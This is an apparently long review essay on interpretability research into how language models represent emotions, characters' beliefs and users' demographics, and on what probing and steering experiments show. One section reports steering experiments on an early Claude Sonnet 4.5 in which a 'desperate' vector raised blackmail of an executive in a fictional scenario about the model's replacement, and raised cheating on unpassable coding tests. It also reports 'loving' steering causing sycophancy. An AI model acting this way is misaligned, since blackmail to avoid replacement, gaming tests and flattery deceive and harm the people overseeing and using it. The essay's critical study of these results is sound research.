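*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), by Zhang and Zhong, reports that emotional structure appears in early layers, peaks before the final layer and remains detectable after hundreds of tokens. Findings are mixed on whether larger models represent emotions more clearly. According to Hollowell's summary, Zhang and Zhong's probes, trained on about 400,000 Reddit utterances, separated six emotions and a neutral category better in larger models. Hollowell found no such improvement in Gemma 2, where a simple classifier picked the right emotion out of 171 about equally well at every size.

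The first component of Gemma's emotion vectors accounted for 31.6% of their variation in the smallest base model and 26.7% in the largest, although it matched valence about equally well in both. Larger models seem to spread the differences between emotions over more directions without making the emotions easier to tell apart. But Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger model's predictions and trained the 27B model from scratch, so the change may not be due to size alone.

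Comparing languages tests whether the structure depends on a particular vocabulary. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied English and Chinese in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into components. For each of 26 emotions in each language, they collected the components that responded to words people associate with that emotion. They then trained a separate program to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from these components.

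The components common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set. A program trained on English ratings could predict Chinese ones, and vice versa, though less accurately than within one language. Valence was again easier to predict than arousal. This is reasonable evidence that some emotional information in the models is not specific to English words.

The title overstates what the method can show. In one configuration, the English "emotion space" contained 8,249 of about 16,000 components, roughly half, so it was hardly specialized. The researchers used human associations to select the components and human ratings to train the program that made the predictions. The study shows that researchers can decode valence and arousal with this help, but not that the models organize emotions by them unaided. The ratings were also of single words, so the test provides little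 evidence about situations.

### Who wrote the passages

Claude wrote the stories for both Anthropic's study and Hollowell's. Claude's characters may express emotions in a more obvious or stereotyped way than real people do, and a vector for grief might then represent how Claude writes about grief. Testing Gemma avoids having the same model write and process the stories, but it doesn't remove any stereotyping in them.

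The choice of material can make a large difference. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that process both text and images. They used stories written by three different models, two collections of face photographs and two sets of synthetic images. The similarities among the six emotions had a median agreement of 0.95 between models given the same material (1 is perfect agreement), but 0.66 between different materials given to the same model. Valence was again more stable than arousal.

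One collection of photographs caused much of the largest change, so these figures may exaggerate the difference between story writers. But Hollowell cites a comparison by van der Ben and colleagues that used only stories. The arousal correlation in their models peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 with one story collection and at 0.41 to 0.45 with the other.

Passages written by people would be a better test. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with emotions. They prompted Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to choose each comment's emotion from a list, then kept the activations for comments the models classified correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They turned these distances into a two-dimensional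 map and rotated it to fit human ratings of valence and arousal as closely as possible.

The fit was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, so the match with human ratings does not depend on Claude's fiction. However, the sample included only the comments that each model classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, and these probably express their emotions more clearly than most.

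The maps also had a V shape, with neutral comments at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Choi and Weber connect this with human ratings, in which very pleasant and very unpleasant feelings both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones. But the decades in the earlier example formed an arch even though they differed only in time. Emotions that differed only in pleasantness might form a similar shape, which would partly match the human map because people tend to rate feelings at both extremes as more arousing. The V shape is therefore not good evidence that the models represent arousal separately from pleasantness.

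### Where the scores are highest

Hollowell checked the emotion vectors of the 27B base model by looking at the tokens on which each vector scored highest in 47,274 documents. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the top token was a numeral, punctuation mark, symbol, blank space or function word. Among the 3,420 highest-scoring documents, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but the highest score fell on that name in only 9 of them. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

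This happens partly because extreme scores in general tend to fall on such tokens. Random directions peaked on them 66% of the time, compared with about 52% for the emotion vectors. Many of the numerals came from anonymized chats, in phrases such as "NAME_1 was overjoyed," where a placeholder replaces the person's name. Earlier research found that models sometimes represent a passage's overall sentiment at names and punctuation marks, so a peak there could still be meaningful. Hollowell can't distinguish between these explanations with his data. He judged the passages around the peaks to be emotionally apt overall, which suggests that a whole passage's score is more trustworthy than any single token's.

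The vectors are also less distinct in ordinary text than their number suggests. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages, and eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token. Hollowell compares the fear vectors to a single detector of racing hearts.

He also found that vectors pointing in similar directions had scores that rose and fell together across the top documents. The correlation between similarity in direction and similarity in scores was 0.91. Two similar directions will usually give similar scores on any text, which means that much of this agreement follows from the arithmetic and doesn't independently confirm the geometry.

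### How much depends on the method

Small technical choices, such as which layer to use, can change the results considerably. Hollowell had planned to use the layer two thirds of the way through each model. The smallest models have 26 layers, so this came to 17.33, which he rounded to 17. In the 2B base model, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. When layer 17 is used for the 2B model, arousal appears to become clearer as base models grow from 2B to 27B, but almost all of that improvement disappears when layer 18 is used instead.

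Such differences make it risky to compare figures from separate studies. In his first study, Hollowell cites a 2026 paper by Jeong, which found that differences in implementation could reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03. This is a good reason to give more weight to Hollowell's comparison of six models, all processed the same way, than to the small gaps between his figures and Anthropic's.

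The shortage of human ratings is easier to address. The standard set, which the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, covers only 45 of the 171 emotions. Hollowell repeated his analysis of the 27B base model with two newer sets that cover 161 and 126 of them, and the second component still correlated with arousal, at 0.64 and 0.50. When he used the newer sets in his second study, the embedding tables of all six models still correlated moderately with valence and only weakly with arousal. The small number of rated words makes the exact correlations uncertain, but it doesn't explain why the embedding tables already reflect valence but barely reflect arousal.

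## Social relations and beliefs in model activations

Suppose instead that Anna puts the letters back and says nothing. That evening her husband, Mark, comes home cheerful, kisses her and asks what she wants for dinner. Anna is furious. She knows about the affair, but he doesn't know that she knows. He owes her an explanation, even if he never gives one.

To follow this scene, a reader has to connect each feeling, belief and debt to the right person, and no single word gives that connection. "Mark betrayed Anna" and "Anna betrayed Mark" contain the same words, but Anna has reason to be angry in the first and Mark in the second. An emotion score averaged over the scene might show that it contains anger, but not who is angry. A model that follows the scene has to track Anna's feelings separately from Mark's and distinguish what Mark believes from what is true.

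### Whose anger it is

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 16 texts that state that two people feel different emotions and then mention both people again. Such a text might read, "Anna is furious but Mark is calm. She looked at him." The anger vector scored high at the word "furious" from the early layers onward. At a later word such as "she", which names no feeling, the score for that person's emotion began low and rose in later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had therefore connected each emotion with the right person. Because the texts name the emotions, they test whether the model tracks who feels what, not whether it can infer emotions from behaviour.

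The team then asked whether a model represents a speaker's anger in the same way as a listener's. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each party an emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. From these dialogues they extracted emotion vectors for the current speaker and for the other party.

The vectors for the current speaker's emotions pointed in nearly the same directions whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. But the vector for the current speaker's anger was almost at right angles to the one for the other speaker's anger, so the model can represent either without the other. The current-speaker and other-speaker vectors arranged the 171 emotions in much the same pattern. The results were similar when the team replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to have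 one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for whoever is not, rather than a separate set for each character. If this holds for Anna and Mark, Anna's anger would lie along one direction while Mark asks about dinner and along another when she answers.

The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also seem to partly represent how the current speaker might react to it. People often sound apologetic when someone is angry with them, so the vector for the other speaker's anger may include the current speaker's apology.

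Anna will probably still be angry an hour later, even while she discusses the dinner. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting state of this kind in the model and found no good evidence of one. They trained their dialogue classifier partly on speakers who had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues, it chose the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases when the speaker hid the feeling, and in 39% when the speaker discussed a neutral topic without expressing it. Both figures are well above the roughly 7% expected from guessing, but the classifier did poorly on ordinary documents, so the team doubted that it had found a lasting state.

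They suggest that the model instead retrieves the emotion when needed, using attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens. A head could retrieve Anna's anger from the activations at "furious" whenever the text returns to her. The late rise at "she" fits this explanation, although the scores alone don't show which heads are responsible. The team also acknowledges that a lasting state might exist in a form that their linear probes missed.

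### What a probe has to beat

A probe for a belief or a relationship can succeed even if the model has inferred nothing about the people involved. Activations are computed from text, so if the wording reveals the answer, the activations usually will too. For example, if only the betrayed characters cry in a set of stories, a probe for betrayal could be 95% accurate on new stories from that set just by detecting words for crying.

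The most direct control is a classifier that uses only the surface words, for example as a count of each word in the passage. If it also reaches 95%, the probe's score is no evidence that the model encoded more than the words themselves. Another control applies the same probe to an untrained model, which has the same design but random internal settings. Probes on untrained models can be quite accurate because a random network still passes information about its input from layer to layer. Training can therefore explain only the trained model's advantage over the untrained one.

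A probe may also learn the task itself instead of detecting information already in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes giving every word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "letter" and 0 for "dinner", and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. If it does almost as well on these labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the activations encode the property being probed.

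Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts a probe's score on a scale between two reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs, such as the words alone, can achieve. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The useful quantity is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe for trust is 90% accurate and the ceiling is 95%. If a baseline using only word counts is 50% accurate, the probe covers 89% of the distance between that floor and the ceiling. If the baseline is 85% accurate, the same probe covers only half. Researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is.

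A probe that fails to beat the floor doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. When a few words in a passage reveal who trusts whom, the floor is too high for a probe to beat, even if the model represents trust well.

### What a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed for beliefs with short stories about people who may have missed something. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap and in the other she doesn't. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher, which gives four combinations:

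| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor doesn't see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." | True, and Noor believes it | True, but Noor doesn't believe it |
| "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." | False, and Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

Researchers recorded the activations of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the end of a statement. They trained separate linear probes on each head to predict whether the statement was true and whether a character believed it. Averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, the best probe for truth was 97.8% accurate. The best probe for belief was 78.3% accurate, and most belief probes did no better than guessing. Another set of probes predicted truth and belief together, choosing among the four possible combinations. The best of these was 79.0% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

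The figures for the character's beliefs are less convincing than they look. A head could encode only whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, as two separate numbers. It would not represent her belief, but a linear probe could still tell all four combinations apart, so the 79.0% doesn't require a represented belief. Whether Noor believes the statement is harder to read from such a head, because she believes it if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. No weighted sum of the two numbers gets more than three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues found that their best heads exceeded 75% by more than chance would explain, but a margin of about three points is weak evidence that the heads represent what someone else believes.

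The two numbers could come largely from the wording. The versions of Noor's story differ only in whether she "sees" or "does not see" the swap. The truth of the statement may also be easy to guess, because most of the stories printed in the paper involve a change for the worse, such as a monkey eating the mangoes, a cat crushing the tomatoes, or the flowers wilting. A classifier given only the statement could often be right by labelling the gloomier statements true. Zhu and colleagues compared their probes with guessing and with the 75% threshold, but not with a classifier given only the words or with an untrained model.

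Their tests on a second collection of stories are better evidence. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar, and then Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. The text never says what Evelyn saw, and moving a belt is neither good nor bad news. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, a few heads in the middle layers still distinguished what the absent character would expect. In Mistral, the heads that did well on one collection tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.86). The words that most influenced the belief directions included those describing the change and whether the character noticed it. Mistral still gave wrong answers to most questions about characters with false beliefs, so these results don't show that it makes good use of the information.

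These were early results from two small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a follow-up, also from 2024, which found that representations of belief become clearer and more reliable in larger models and after post-training. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same head-by-head design to models that process images as well as text, and again found that linear probes could separate combinations of beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) instead study how a model computes what a character believes.

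### What a model infers about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether a chatbot's activations encode its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had two language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user belonged to a given category, such as adolescents or college-educated people. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B at its last word. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. Probes trained on activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence, were almost as accurate.

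Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally increased in deeper layers, and they took this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. However, the last word of the added sentence is always "is", which carries no information about the user until the layers add it from the conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth whether the layers added an estimate of the user's age or just a trace of the word "homework".

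Garg computed a floor from the text alone and compared it with the claims of four well-known probing studies, including one about users' demographics. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained others. The floor is probably high for the 13,900 generated conversations, because they were written under instructions to show traits such as the user's gender. The model may still estimate users' demographics, but high accuracy on these conversations is weak evidence that it does.

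Chen and colleagues also displayed the estimates to 19 people as they talked to the chatbot. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 people had at least a college degree, 11 were women, and probably all were in the "adult" category (18 to 64). If so, always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have been right about 86% of the time on average. The estimates improved as the conversations went on, but some of the improvement may be because the display began at "unknown" for everyone.

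The probes' mistakes are more informative than their successes. One man, who hadn't mentioned his gender, noticed that the display showed him as a woman and that the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the estimate was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. These cases are only anecdotes, but we would expect them if the probes were reading the model's own guess.

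Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes to predict a model's guesses about the user from its activations during a conversation. They gave three newer models about 58,000 conversations, roughly half of them real chats and the rest prompts designed to get past safety training, and collected each model's guesses by asking it multiple-choice questions about the user.

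For comparison, they trained other probes on short requests that opened with an explicit clue about the user. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which weights rare and common categories equally and equals 1 when every prediction is correct. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new requests with explicit clues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. The information was in the activations, but the probes trained on explicit clues had learned to detect something else. High accuracy on artificial conversations, such as those in the 2024 study, is therefore a poor guide to what a probe detects in ordinary ones. The 0.70 score also measures agreement with the model's own answers, not with the facts about the user.

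*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used real conversations from users who had reported their demographics. Its probes predicted these demographics better than both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. As the title suggests, a probe could do this by detecting the topic, if different groups tend to ask about different things. Such an inference may be only a stereotype. In an example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a user mentions enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender in an imaginary Wikipedia entry.

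### Relations between named people

None of these studies probes for closeness, kinship, rank or trust between named people. Estimating Anna's age, or even Mark's beliefs, from a model's activations doesn't show that the model represents how the two are related. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found components in Google's Gemma models that respond to how social a word's meaning is, but a component that responds to "friendship" may not distinguish Anna's friends from her enemies. The evidence for social relations in activations is therefore much weaker than the evidence for dates, where Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on thousands of people and works that the probes had not seen.

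Researchers could easily design a direct test. They could write pairs of stories that differ only in who does what, such as "Anna gave Mark her house key" and "Mark gave Anna his house key", and train a probe to identify who is trusting whom. Replacing "her" and "his" with "the" would give both sentences the same words, so a classifier that only counted words could do no better than guess. The probe would then have to work on new names and on situations unlike those in its training, such as a loan without a receipt. Researchers would still need to compare the results with those from an untrained model, because even a random network can preserve some information about word order.

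Kinship would allow a stricter test. From "Ruth is Leah's mother, and Leah is Tom's mother", a reader can infer that Ruth is Tom's grandmother without reading it in the text. If a probe could recover such unstated relations in new families from a trained model, but not from an untrained one, the trained model would have to be combining relations and not just storing the ones it had read. Trust is harder to test this way, because Anna may trust Mark, and Mark may trust his brother, without Anna trusting the brother.

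## What happens when the representations are changed

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Even if a probe correctly identified who trusts whom in thousands of new stories, the model might not use that information. Similarly, GPT-2's representations of the weekdays form a circle, but this does not show that it can do calendar arithmetic.

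Researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They can also use activation patching, in which they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and copy activations from one run into the other. Sometimes they copy only the value along a single direction. Ablation replaces a value with zero or with its average, which removes the information it carried.

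In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, and the first represents pleasantness. A pleasant text gives (3, 1) and an unpleasant one gives (−2, 4). Replacing the pleasant text's first number with the unpleasant text's, which is patching, gives (−2, 1). Ablating the original 3 gives (0, 1), and steering it by −10 gives (−7, 1). If no real text ever produces a pleasantness below −4, the model has had no training on values like −7, and its response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. Patching is safer because the −2 came from a real text, although the combination (−2, 1) might still never occur.

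### From one unit to one direction

In an early experiment of this kind, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network only to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. The training data was 82 million Amazon product reviews, none of them labelled as favourable or unfavourable. Using all 4,096 of the network's units, the researchers classified film reviews with 92.9% accuracy, and using just one unit they reached 92.3%.

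Radford and colleagues then fixed that unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 it produced praise such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. The unit therefore affected the output but did not fully control it, since one of the negative samples began "Great little item."

Product reviews are a favourable case, because whether the customer liked the product affects almost every sentence. The researchers chose them because they were similar to the texts they wanted to classify. On a large set of business reviews, the whole network reached 95.2% accuracy, slightly below the 95.6% of a classifier that used only common words and short phrases. The experiment shows that prediction alone can produce a representation of a writer's attitude, and that the network uses it, but much of that attitude is visible in the choice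 of words.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found the same distinction along a direction involving many units in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained only to predict text. To test whether the models used this direction, they took pairs of phrases from real film reviews, one positive and one negative, and copied the model's activation along a single direction from one phrase to the other. In a Pythia model, copying along a random direction reversed the model's classification of the review 0.6% of the time. The direction found by a linear probe reversed it 16.8% of the time, and one trained specifically to change the model's answers reversed it 53.5% of the time.

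The probe had therefore found a direction that the model uses, but not the one that matters most. A probe is trained to separate positive from negative examples, so it can pick up differences that have little effect on the answer. Training a direction for its effect on the answer has the opposite risk, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, because it may succeed by producing unusual activations. It helps that they trained the direction on simple made-up reviews and tested it on real ones.

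They also ablated the trained direction at every token and every layer of a larger Pythia model, using only reviews that the model had originally classified correctly. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Looking up a feeling or a belief

Tigges and colleagues used short stories to test whether a model connects a feeling with a particular person, which isn't necessary for recognizing a negative review. In each story, one person hates parties and another loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to continue a sentence such as "John feels very". The answer should depend on what the story said about John several sentences earlier.

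One experiment changed the information stored at different points in the text and measured how much the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong words shrank. The model's attention was kept fixed so that it could not compensate by attending to other words. Changing a whole phrase such as "John hates parties," including the comma, shrank the gap by 75%. Changing only the words before the comma shrank it by 38%, and changing only the comma shrank it by 37%. The model had apparently stored a summary of John's attitude at the comma and used it later.

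Such summaries mattered more when irrelevant text separated the attitude from the question. With about 22 extra tokens after each phrase, changing the representation at the full stop had a slightly larger effect than changing the representations of all the words before it. This supports the suggestion by Sofroniew and colleagues that a model retrieves a character's emotion when the text returns to that character. It also makes it more plausible that some of the high emotion scores Hollowell found on punctuation were meaningful.

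In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues used interventions to trace a similar lookup for beliefs. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object and may not know what the other has done. For example, Ben fills a bottle with water and Carla fills a cup with tea. The model gives each character and object a kind of label that records the order in which the story introduced them, and it stores copies of these labels at the word for the state, such as "tea". When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model uses her label and the cup's to find the matching state, then retrieves the word. If the story says that Ben can see Carla, the model creates another label linking them and uses it to add what she did to what he believes.

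A model could therefore answer questions about a character's beliefs without keeping a continuous record of that character's mind. Most of the procedure isn't specific to minds, since a model could use the same labels to track which shelf holds which box. One step is closer to reasoning about belief because it depends on who can see whom, but the stories state that explicitly. A reader of the story about Anna, by contrast, has to infer that Mark doesn't know what Anna found.

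According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues decoded beliefs from a model's representations and also showed that manipulating those representations changed how well the model answered questions about what characters believe.

### What Claude prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding an emotion vector, then asked it how an unspecified man felt. The vector made the matching emotion word more likely and other emotion words less likely. To check whether the vectors also carried over events from the stories used to build them, they asked the steered model "What just happened?" It described no such events and usually replied that it lacked context. Choi and Weber report that directions derived from Reddit comments can also make generated text more pleasant or unpleasant, so the basic effect doesn't depend on stories written by Claude.

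A more demanding experiment tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The team had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. From these they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

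The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion scores at the words describing it. The "blissful" score correlated with the ratings at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. To test whether the model used these representations, they split the activities into two equal groups. They added an emotion vector at the words describing activities in only one group, then had the model make all the choices again.

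Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity 212 points ahead of another should win about 77% of the time, and one 303 points behind about 15%. Across the 35 vectors tried, the more strongly an emotion's score had correlated with the original ratings, the more its vector changed them (correlation 0.85).

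In a follow-up with "blissful" and "hostile", the scores predicted preferences about equally well at different layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Probing alone would not have singled out the middle layers.

How well an emotion's score predicted preferences depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is, as judged by a language model (a correlation of 0.76). A single distinction between pleasant and unpleasant could therefore produce most of the pattern, so the correlation of 0.85 doesn't show that the model uses 35 separate emotions when it chooses.

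The strength of the steering is a bigger problem. The preference experiment used a strength of 0.5, meaning the added vectors were half as large as a typical activation at the same layer. When the team asked the model to describe what it is like to defraud elderly people, adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3 made it call the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the answer no longer mentioned fraud and was about "the joy of making someone's day brighter". Some activities may therefore have risen in the ratings because the model no longer represented what they were.

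### Desperation, calm and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues used much weaker steering, at most a tenth the size of a typical activation, to study more complex behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another test, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The lists used to check the program all contain evenly spaced numbers, so the model can cheat with a formula that works only for such lists.

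The table gives the rates of blackmail in one version of the email scenario and of cheating on the list task. The vector was either added or subtracted at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

The list task was one of seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Across all seven, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the team subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. The same change with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

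Adding "desperate" more than tripled the rate of blackmail, while adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero. The effect must therefore depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. The increase alone would have been weak evidence that desperation was involved, because almost any large disturbance might make a model behave erratically.

Other vectors help rule out simpler explanations. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain the results. Nervousness and desperation are both agitated feelings, but subtracting "nervous" made blackmail more common while subtracting "desperate" made it less common, so arousal alone can't explain the results either. With "nervous" subtracted, the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Adding a little anger also increased blackmail, but adding more made the model expose the affair to the whole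 company, which destroyed its leverage. These differences suggest, more strongly than the preference experiment did, that the model uses distinctions finer than valence and arousal.

The steering also did more than add emotional language. When the team subtracted the "calm" vector, the model's reasoning on the list task included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added the "desperate" vector, the model cheated just as often, but its reasoning showed no clear signs of emotion. We would expect to see emotional words there if the vector led to cheating only by making the model write them.

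Although adding "calm" improved some behaviors, it also increased sycophancy, which is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Adding "happy" or "loving" did the same, while subtracting these emotions made the model harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model without steering politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible."

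The blackmail figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sofroniew and colleagues say the released model rarely behaves this way. They used the early version because the released one too often identifies the scenario as a test. The figures therefore show what effect the vectors can have in an artificial scenario, not how often people using Claude would encounter blackmail.

These results also don't show that desperation works in the model as it does in people. Human desperation involves hormones and a racing heart, and it usually lasts from one sentence to the next. The model could instead have learned from thrillers that a desperate character who discovers a secret will use it, and that an enraged one will tell everyone, whether or not real people behave this way. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable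 whether emotional computations in language models can teach us about those in brains.

The experiments don't show that the model feels desperate, either. Adding a vector also changes which emotion words the model is likely to write after "I feel", so the model's statements about its own feelings depend partly on the same representations. Those statements therefore aren't independent evidence that the representations involve experience.

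### Emotion neurons and circuits

An emotion vector changes many units at once, so steering with it doesn't show which parts of the network normally produce the emotion. Other researchers have looked for smaller parts, such as individual units, or neurons, that respond selectively to one emotion. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues found such neurons in Llama models in 2025, and that the neurons' distribution varied with model size.

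In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) tested whether emotion-sensitive neurons affect the output of three models that process speech. Switching off the neurons selected for one emotion mainly damaged recognition of that emotion, while amplifying them made the models more likely to report it. This selective effect is strong evidence that the neurons matter for recognition, but the models learned from sound as well as text, so they may have learned to recognize anger partly from tone of voice.

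In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang and colleagues traced how neurons and attention heads work together to produce emotional text, in networks they call emotion circuits. Adjusting a circuit controlled the emotion of the generated text more accurately than prompting for the emotion or steering with a vector, and the text was also more expressive. The study covered six basic emotions in English, and they had not yet tested whether the circuits survive further training.

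Wang and colleagues conclude that emotional expression in language models comes from distributed internal computation and is not a surface artefact of word co-occurrence. The circuits are good evidence of internal computation, but they don't show that co-occurrence is unimportant. A model can learn a structure from co-occurring words and still use it in a long internal computation. For example, Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from word counts, and Engels and colleagues showed that two models calculate with such a circle. To show that emotion circuits contain more than word counts could supply, researchers would need to compare the circuits with what the counts predict. Intervening on the finished model doesn't provide that comparison.

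### Assistants and base models

Radford et al. and Tigges et al. studied networks trained only to predict text. The experiments on preferences, blackmail, cheating and sycophancy all involved steering a post-trained assistant.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's base and post-trained versions without steering, scoring both on the same emotion vectors just before each reply. The two versions' scores correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised the scores for feelings such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The two versions also had similar preferences among the 64 activities, except that post-training lowered the ratings of harmful ones.

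This suggests that the model acquired much of the relevant structure before post-training. But when the team asked the base model how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, it answered that it was an AI assistant created by Anthropic. Its training text probably included writing about such assistants, or even by them, so its preferences could reflect descriptions of how a chatbot should behave as well as what people have written about their own likes and dislikes.

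## Tests of models against people

Steering can show that a model uses a representation of desperation or belief, but the model's answers may still differ from a person's. Researchers compare their answers by giving people and models the same questions. Most of these come from psychology and are about what a character in a short story feels or believes. The characters are invented, so researchers can't check an answer against what a real person felt. Instead, they compare the model's answer with the one most people give or with a key that psychologists wrote.

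### Inferring feelings

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) bases its test on appraisal theory, which holds that a feeling depends on how a person evaluates an event as well as on the event itself. In one story, Amy applies to a state college and a private one. She wants to attend one of them, and she thinks either that she can influence the decision or that it is mostly random. The theory predicts that a rejection from the college she wants will frustrate her if she thought she had some control and disappoint her if she didn't.

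The researchers left out one piece of information (Amy's goal, her sense of control, the outcome or her feeling) and asked people and models to infer it from the rest. For example, they asked which college Amy wanted if she thought she had some influence, got into the state college and was joyful. Other stories varied whether an outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. The 20 background stories yielded 1,280 questions, half of which included a picture of the character's face. Together, the 567 participants gave about 20 answers to each question.

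A person's agreement score is how often their answers matched the most common answer among the other participants, and a model's is how often its answers matched the most common human answer. Guessing would score 25% on feelings, which had four options, and 50% on everything else. The table shows some results for the questions without pictures.

| What had to be inferred | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
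| Feeling (goal and control stories) | 64% | 62% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Outcome (goal and control stories) | 92% | 81% (GPT-4) |
| Goal | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) |
| Sense of control | 73% | 87% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Outcome (safety and expectation stories) | 76% | 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Safety | 70% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A model can beat people on this measure without understanding Amy any better than they do. Suppose 14 of 20 people answer "disappointed" and six answer "frustrated". People then match the majority answer 70% of the time on average, while a model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%.

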